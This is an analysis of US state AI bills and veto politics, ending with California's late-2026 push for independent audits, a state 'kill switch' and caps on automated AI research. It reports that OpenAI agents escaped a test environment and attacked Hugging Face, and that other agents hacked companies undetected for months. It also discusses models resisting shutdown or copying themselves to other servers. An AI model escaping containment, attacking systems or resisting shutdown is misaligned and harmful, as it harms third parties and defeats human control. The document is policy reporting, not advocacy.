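| California AB 2930 (2024) | Passed the Assembly | Author withdrew it after a Senate committee narrowed it | No public position |
| California AB 1018 (2025–26) | Assembly, 50–16 | No Senate floor vote | In talks with the author |
| New York AI Act (2025) | Passed the Senate | Assembly | No reported objection |
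| Illinois POWER Act (2026) | No final vote | Talks between interest groups broke down | Wanted a comprehensive bill |

### Connecticut: a veto threat that prevented a vote

Senator James Maroney's SB 2 would have required AI developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as software treating some job or loan applicants unfairly because of their race. It would also have penalised some deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people. Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, and Google had dropped its opposition and become neutral. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,000 companies, opposed it.

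Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, thought the bill premature and feared it would harm the state's technology sector. The Senate passed it two days after a proposed compromise failed to satisfy him. All 24 Democrats, exactly two thirds of the Senate, voted for the bill, and all 12 Republicans voted against it. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) called the vote an unusually public break with the governor.

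Senators knew that Lamont objected to the bill, so a reluctant member could vote yes and rely on him to block it. Tony Hwang, a Republican, seemed especially likely to do this. He said, "I dearly want to support this bill," but he voted no because he was not comfortable supporting it without knowing how it would affect people. The Democrats' unanimous support is harder to interpret because their leaders had made the bill a party priority, which gave doubtful members a reason to vote yes whatever Lamont did.

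House Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, had warned Maroney before the Senate vote that he was unlikely to call the bill for a vote unless Maroney addressed the administration's concerns. Quietly holding the bill back would have spared Lamont from openly threatening a veto, which he generally disliked doing. After the Senate vote, Ritter suggested that he might call the bill unless the administration said, "We would veto the bill."

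Lamont then told reporters that he would veto the bill. The decision not to bring the bill to a House vote came shortly afterwards, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), by the Connecticut business association CBIA. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributed the bill's apparent defeat to the standoff between Ritter and Lamont.

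After Lamont's threat, House members could still have passed the bill, taken credit for it and left him to veto it. If many of them had wanted to do that, they would probably have pressed Ritter for a vote. Ritter may have wanted to save the last days of the session for bills that could become law, or to spare a governor of his own party a public fight. Some House Democrats may also have agreed with Lamont and been glad not to vote.

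The Connecticut Senate passed another version in 2025, after supporters removed the ban on algorithmic discrimination. News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* reported that Gary Winfield, a Democrat, voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole". He thought the bill did too little, so his vote doesn't fit the explanation that members vote for bills they think do too much because they expect a veto. Removing the ban also looks more like an attempt to win over Governor Lamont or the House than preparation for a symbolic vote.

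Lamont again threatened a veto, and News 12 Connecticut's *Thousands of bills didn't pass this year* quoted his worry about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" across the states. The House took no vote for the second year in a row, so Lamont had again stopped an AI bill without vetoing it. *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), a statement from the Connecticut Senate Democrats, blamed his threat for the lack of a vote.

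### Florida: a governor who wanted the bill

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, campaigned for SB 482, which he called an AI Bill of Rights. It would have required parental consent before minors could use companion chatbots, which simulate friendships or other relationships, and made companies tell users when they were dealing with AI. It would also have restricted state contracts with certain AI vendors and some uses of AI-generated likenesses, according to FSU College of Law's *AI Governance*. The bill passed the Appropriations Committee 18 to 0 and the full Senate 35 to 2 on 4 March, according to the Florida Senate's bill history (2026). It died in the House nine days later without a vote.

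House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, argued that AI was a matter for the federal government. Calvin Hughes (2026), in *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House*, reported that Perez had said in February that he had "massive concerns" about Florida's ability to deal with technology at all. Perez may have had other motives, since Caputo (2026), in *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’*, described his House as staunchly opposed to most of DeSantis's ideas. But he did not block everything connected with AI. WLRN (2026) reported that the House had begun to move a version of DeSantis's data centre bill.

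Senators had no reason to expect a veto, because DeSantis was asking for the bill. But they could expect Perez to stop it, since his doubts were public and the House version was already stalling. In the earlier model, *p* is the chance that a bill takes effect as written, and a hostile speaker lowers it just as a hostile governor does. A senator who disliked the bill could therefore vote yes to please DeSantis and rely on the House to block it. This makes the 35–2 vote weaker evidence of sincere support than it would be if Perez had promised a House vote.

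DeSantis tried again in a special session in April. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) reported that the Senate passed a refiled version by 37 votes to 1, and BillSponsor's *Florida Senate Bill 2* (2026) lists it as having failed in the House the next day. The House's first refusal had given senators even less reason to think their vote would produce a law, and the bill gained two yes votes in the Senate. The expected-veto explanation predicts such a gain, but two absences in March could account for it.

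### Utah: pressure from the White House

HB 286 is the only bill in the table that would have regulated frontier developers. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored it. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that the bill would have required large AI companies to review catastrophic risks and harms to children, publish plans for dealing with them and report safety incidents to the state. It would also have protected whistleblowers and allowed civil penalties. A House committee supported it unanimously in late January, before the White House publicly objected.

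On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Republican leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", without naming any provision or giving a legal argument. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when reporters asked.

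The president's December 2025 order had exempted child safety from his plan for federal pre-emption, so Fiefia had some reason to think the administration would accept a bill framed around children. The law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out that the administration opposed it anyway. Its memo had no legal force, and Utah's lawmakers could still have passed the bill.

Utah House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside on the calendar, and it never got a final vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the White House memo came just days before Snider's motion. But KUER reported that the bill had been stuck since the beginning of February, so the memo cannot have caused the whole delay. The White House may have applied pressure privately before then, or House leaders may have had their own doubts. House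 Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill.

Governor Spencer Cox had told a conference in Washington that "regulation should be left to the states". He did not promise to sign HB 286, but legislators had little reason to expect a veto. House leaders set the bill aside, which spared Republican members from having to choose between a colleague and a president of their own party.

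A separate bill on companion chatbots passed the House and went to the Senate, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). House members were evidently willing to regulate AI products that children use. The failed bill also placed safety duties on the largest developers. Those duties may have been what the White House objected to, though it did not say so in its memo.

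### California: an author who held back her own bills

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 would have made companies assess automated decision tools for discrimination and tell people when using one to make an important decision about them. Plural's *AB 2930* (2024) shows that the Assembly passed it on 21 May 2024. KQED reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee then limited the bill to employment and that Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. She said she would return with a stronger bill the next year.

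Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against AB 2930, as did nearly 100 companies from other industries, including the drug maker Pfizer and the dating company Bumble. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would have affected businesses in almost every district, because it covered software used to screen job applicants or set insurance terms.

Its successor, AB 1018, passed the Assembly in June 2025 by 50 votes to 16, with 13 members not voting, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* (2026). The vote on SB 1047 had been almost the same, 48 to 16 with 15 not voting. All 50 ayes came from Democrats, so ten of the party's 60 members did not vote for AB 1018. Of the four Democrats still in the Assembly who had voted against SB 1047, only Jacqui Irwin voted for AB 1018. Newsom had not openly opposed the bill, so the ten missing Democratic votes are weaker evidence against the expected-veto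 explanation than they would be if he had.

More than 70 opponents fought AB 1018 in the Senate. Hospitals warned that it would harm patient care, and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, estimated that it could cost the state up to $300 million a year. Its supporters had already exempted generative AI models and delayed an audit requirement until 2030. In September, on the last day of the session, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to allow more time for talks with opponents and Newsom.

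Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that she thought it could have passed but that its backers paused it to work with the governor. If she was right, they gave up a likely victory in the Senate because they wanted a law and Newsom might have vetoed the bill. But Gordon had an interest in making the bill look strong, and with so many lobbyists working against it, the Senate vote was probably not certain.

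Two Senate committees approved AB 1018 in 2025, and Bauer-Kahan revived the bill in August 2026. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), by the business group OCBC, described the new text as substantially narrower. The bill was ready for a Senate floor vote on 30 August, but it does not appear among the next day's actions in Sepulveda's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026). After two years of concessions, the session ended without the full Senate ever voting on the bill.

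### Illinois: a governor who rejected a smaller bill

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, but they could not agree that year on the POWER Act, which would set rules for data centres' use of water and energy. The bill failed to pass in the spring, and talks between environmental groups, unions and the data centre industry broke down during the autumn veto session, a short sitting when lawmakers can respond to vetoes and take up other bills. The groups disagreed about issues such as backup diesel generators and payments to local communities. Representative Robyn Gabel, the House sponsor, told reporters that "everything" remained unresolved, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026).

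Senator Ram Villivalam, the Senate sponsor, offered a 48-page alternative to the 638-page bill. It focused on agreements between developers and local governments, and required studies of water and energy use instead of settling the hardest questions. Environmental groups dismissed it as a "skinny" bill and called for a moratorium until lawmakers could pass a full one. The industry and the unions opposed a moratorium, arguing that one would send investment to states with weaker protections.

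Governor Pritzker's office said the shorter bill was "not aligned with the Governor's principles" and that it wanted "comprehensive and nation leading legislation". His objection gave legislators a reason to keep negotiating over a broader bill, whereas Lamont's had led the Connecticut House to drop the subject. The shorter bill was unlikely to pass that week anyway, because the state constitution requires more time to pass a bill than lawmakers had left. Negotiators hoped to finish a new text by 18 December, in time for a vote before the newly elected legislature took office.

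## California in late 2026: a governor asks for more than lawmakers had passed

By late November 2026, Newsom was asking lawmakers to let the state shut down dangerous AI models in an emergency. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that required developers to be able to shut down their own models. Lawmakers had since passed two milder bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which prepare for independent checks on AI systems but do not require any developer to undergo one.

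### The two bills lawmakers passed

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, creates a class of "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which organizations qualify and convene working groups on safety standards. A press release from McNerney's office, *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary, so developers can decline an assessment.

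AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out certain AI audits without joining a state registry. Auditors cannot examine a company if they have a financial interest in it that would compromise their independence, and they cannot negotiate for a job there during the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

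An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final rule applies only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired the following month still has a reason to be lenient.

SB 813 changed much more. The 2025 version would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Lawmakers dropped that presumption and gave the work to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. In 2026 they dropped the commission too. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records these changes in successive summaries of the bill.

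The Senate passed the version with a commission by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, and approved the final version, without the commission, by 37 to 0. McNerney's office gave the Assembly vote as 53 to 4 on the night the bill passed, with no vote recorded for 23 of the 80 seats. That was one vote short of the majority needed to override a veto, though members may have added votes later. Legislators had little reason to expect a veto, because Newsom's working group had stressed independent evaluation in 2025.

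The Assembly passed AB 1405 with 62 votes in favour in 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August. The Government Operations Agency had estimated that running the bill's programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). In June 2026, the lawmakers behind AB 1405 and SB 813 announced that they would amend the two bills to work together. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as that bill's sponsor.

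Newsom signed both bills on 9 September, so California had written rules for auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. That order makes some sense, because opponents of the Illinois bill had complained that no accredited auditors existed. But the companies that most need checking are the least likely to hire an auditor voluntarily.

### The executive order of 18 September

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California later sued OpenAI over the attack, KALW reported in *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

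Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom responded to this and other incidents with an executive order. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* cites agents that had hacked companies, some of them undetected for months, but names no company. It also cites apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to make biological weapons.

The order's immediate instructions brought deadlines forward. SB 813 gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how verification organisations would qualify, and Newsom changed the date to 1 May 2027. He also told the agency to have the auditor registry ready by 1 December 2027, 13 months before the deadline in AB 1405.

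On everything else, he asked only for advice. The agency had until 16 November to consult national experts and report on whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verifiers inside the largest developers' offices for regular audits
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already publish or file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
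- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model

The last item was a response to a gap in SB 53, which counts many incidents as critical only if they kill or injure someone. Agents can break into another company's computers without hurting anybody.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill the governor had vetoed. The order put no new duty on any company. A governor can tell state agencies to work faster, but he needs the Legislature to make private developers install a shutdown system or let auditors in.

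### What the November report recommended

Newsom released the agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts had advised on it: Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Rob Reich of Stanford; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer.

Its recommendations go well beyond SB 53, under which each company writes its own safety framework and can comply by promising little, as long as it does what it promised. The state would instead set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

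The report also recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, CalMatters reported. A company that hires its own auditor can avoid the strict ones, and auditors know this. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

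#### The shutdown power

The "kill switch" is a set of procedures. A developer would have to plan with its cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access to a model. Independent testers would regularly check that the plan works and that a model could not resist it or copy parts of itself to other servers. These details come from *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

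The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a problem. The state could step in only if the danger was grave and the developer could not or would not act. Its order would stay in force while the developer appealed. A court case could last months, and an agent attacking a hospital or bank would do its damage much sooner.

An emergency order could still fail because, as the report acknowledges, it is hard to disable a model once copies are running on independent servers. The power would therefore work best on models that a company still hosts. SB 1047's shutdown rule had the same limit.

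#### Incident reports and automated research

Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The report would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Lawmakers had removed contractors from SB 53 in 2025, and the governor's advisers wanted to restore their protection.

The most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap such research if it created a material risk of catastrophe. But the report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session, a campaign that wants an immediate cap, quotes this line in *Newsom* on its website.

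Those who favor waiting argue that nobody yet knows where to set the limit, and that a badly chosen one could stop harmless work, including safety research. Campaigners reply that the technology moves faster than government, so by the time the danger is clear it may be too late to act. A standby power is a reasonable compromise only if the state gets useful information early, which makes the disclosure rule essential. If the cap depends on companies' own figures, someone would need to check them.

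#### What SB 1047 had already contained

The table compares the main recommendations with the final text of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Recommendation in November 2026 | In SB 1047? |
|---|---|
| Safety standards set by the state | Partly. It banned unreasonably risky releases, but developers wrote their own safety protocols |
| Independent testing from training to deployment | Partly. It required yearly outside audits |
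| Developers able to shut down their models | Yes |
| State power to order an emergency shutdown | Partly. The attorney general could act against an imminent threat |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes |
| Public funding for computing through CalCompute | Partly. It planned the public cluster but provided no money |
| Disclosure of computing power used for automated research | No |
| Standby power to cap automated research | No |

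Only the two measures on automated research are entirely new. The shutdown requirement is the clearest reversal, because Newsom blocked it in 2024 and his administration now recommends it, with a state power to enforce it. In the text published by LegiPlex, the CalCompute plan depended on lawmakers funding it later. The new report proposes funding it through a surcharge on the fees companies pay their auditors.

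The report does not bring back SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Mandatory standards could have the same effect, but only if they specify what a company must do when its model fails a test.

### A request with 30 days to run

On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He expected the next governor and Legislature to act anyway, but thought it would take them five or six months longer.

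The governor had little time left. The two-year session ended on 30 November, and all unfinished bills died. New legislators were due to take their seats on 7 December, meet for about two hours to organise, and then break until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra, the Democratic governor-elect, was due to take office. Micheli told KALW that an earlier special session was unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026).

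Newsom could have called a special session himself. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he said he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree first. That was sensible, because a governor can summon lawmakers but cannot make them pass anything. His plan on wildfire liability had just failed in the Senate, by his own account one or two votes short.

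By 1 December Newsom was planning another executive order. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that he would issue it the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but did not name them. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, which would make his voluntary system compulsory, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to "pace" AI development. Newsom still preferred a special session because the laws could then take effect immediately, but Becerra was now more likely to call one.

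### How others replied

Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with lawmakers on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list did not include a cap on automated research. He may have left it out for brevity, but the omission gives lawmakers less reason to assume he would sign one.

Legislative leaders had not agreed to a special session when Newsom made his request. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, had already promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once lawmakers returned. She made the promise at a hearing in late October, three weeks before Leathley (2026) reported it in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Lawmakers were therefore already planning to act without Newsom's direction, even if they did not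 share his timetable.

The Legislature has lost its most experienced author of frontier AI bills, Scott Wiener, who won Nancy Pelosi's former seat in Congress. He has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

Anthropic welcomed the report's support for independent evaluation. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group in 2025 and is now the company's chief global affairs officer, gave the statement. In October, Anthropic had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI systems that pose severe risks. That power would be narrower than the emergency power in the report, because a judge would have to agree before a system was stopped.

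Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the governor's advisers on automated research. On 30 November he proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. The wait would apply to each such model, whereas the advisers' report would have California use its cap only once officials saw a serious risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quoted Representative Greg Casar, who thought even Amodei's proposal too weak and wants a ban on AI that humans cannot control.

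Amodei's support makes a strict bill easier to pass, but the industry may still oppose this one. Companies often support regulation in general and then fight over thresholds, penalties and who hires the auditor. The attorney general was also suing OpenAI that week.

### Why Newsom changed his position

The incidents best explain what Newsom asked for. In 2024 he said that AI law should rest on empirical evidence, and by September 2026 he could cite real cases of agents escaping their developers' control. A shutdown procedure and wider incident reports address that problem. The report's baseline standards for all AI companies also fit his earlier complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. He could therefore change his mind about the shutdown without abandoning everything in his veto message.

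The timing is slightly awkward for this explanation, because the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, while lawmakers were still in session, and Newsom ordered the study after they had finished. But some of the facts came out late. When Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, McNerney said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that "just this week" people had learned of the threat from powerful models working with agents. A governor who wanted expert advice before proposing a law could hardly have had a bill ready by the end of August.

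Public opinion had probably made the change easier. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported mounting scepticism and fear about AI companies. McNerney's office said that nearly six in ten Americans lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But polls had also favoured SB 1047, and Newsom still vetoed it. Public opinion can explain the shift only if voters had come to care much more about the issue, and the incidents are the most obvious reason they would.

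Newsom's expected run for president is harder to assess. He promoted the report in Washington, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that he attacked Trump for leaving AI companies to police themselves. He also asked Congress to adopt California's framework as a minimum. All this would help a candidate seeking the Democratic nomination. But in 2024, observers cited the same ambition to explain his veto. Ambition can account for both decisions only if the political rewards changed in between. They may have, because by 2026 industry leaders were asking for stricter rules and he could oppose Trump on the issue.

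The end of Newsom's term explains why he hurried better than it explains what he asked for. He would get credit for proposing a strict law, while Becerra would have to enforce it and answer any complaint that it had driven companies away. A departing governor also has less to lose by asking for something lawmakers may refuse. Newsom's demand for action within 30 days, when lawmakers were scheduled to meet for only two hours, looks a little like position-taking, which is not limited to legislators.

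Still, the request was more than a gesture. Newsom had commissioned the report in September, his administration had drafted bills, and his successor had promised to continue the work. The law also had a good chance of passing in 2027, which suggests he wanted more than to be seen demanding it. Asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he said he was doing his job leading his own. Most likely, the incidents changed what he thought was necessary, and politics made him more willing to say so forcefully.

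### What a vote in 2027 could reveal

California lawmakers may soon vote on a strict bill that the governor has asked for, which would be a first for the state. Newsom's position on SB 1047 was unknown when they voted on it, and SB 53 had lost its strictest parts by the time of its vote. Becerra has not promised to sign any particular text, but he has asked for independent verification and a shutdown power.

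If the expected-veto explanation is right, some members who supported SB 1047 will now hesitate. The member in the earlier example, who gains 2 from a yes vote and would lose 5 from a strict law, votes yes if a veto is likely but not if the governor is likely to sign.

But the gain may also have changed. If public alarm has raised it from 2 to 5, the member votes yes again, even though the first yes vote depended on an expected veto. The incidents may also have persuaded the member that the law would do more good than harm. Strong support in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about whether the 2024 votes were sincere.

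A fall in support would be more informative, because the incidents, public opinion and Anthropic's position all make a yes vote easier than it was in 2024. If Democrats who voted for SB 1047 still backed away from a similarly strict bill, one of the few obvious reasons would be that the governor was more likely to sign it. Another would be heavier lobbying of lawmakers. The best comparison would include only members who took part in both votes and leave out any late ayes.

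The lack of a special session in December would reveal very little about how strict a law legislators wanted. New members had barely arrived, the old bills had died, and a new governor was four weeks from taking office. Even lawmakers who wanted the strictest possible law had reason to wait for him.

A strict bill could also be stopped or weakened before any floor vote. The Appropriations Committee could hold it because of its cost, as happened to AB 1405 in 2025. The legislators who introduced it could make the audits voluntary or postpone them for years. When lawmakers cut the audits from SB 53, they may have been guessing what Newsom would accept. If they cut audits again in 2027, they could not easily blame the governor, because Becerra has publicly asked for independent verification.
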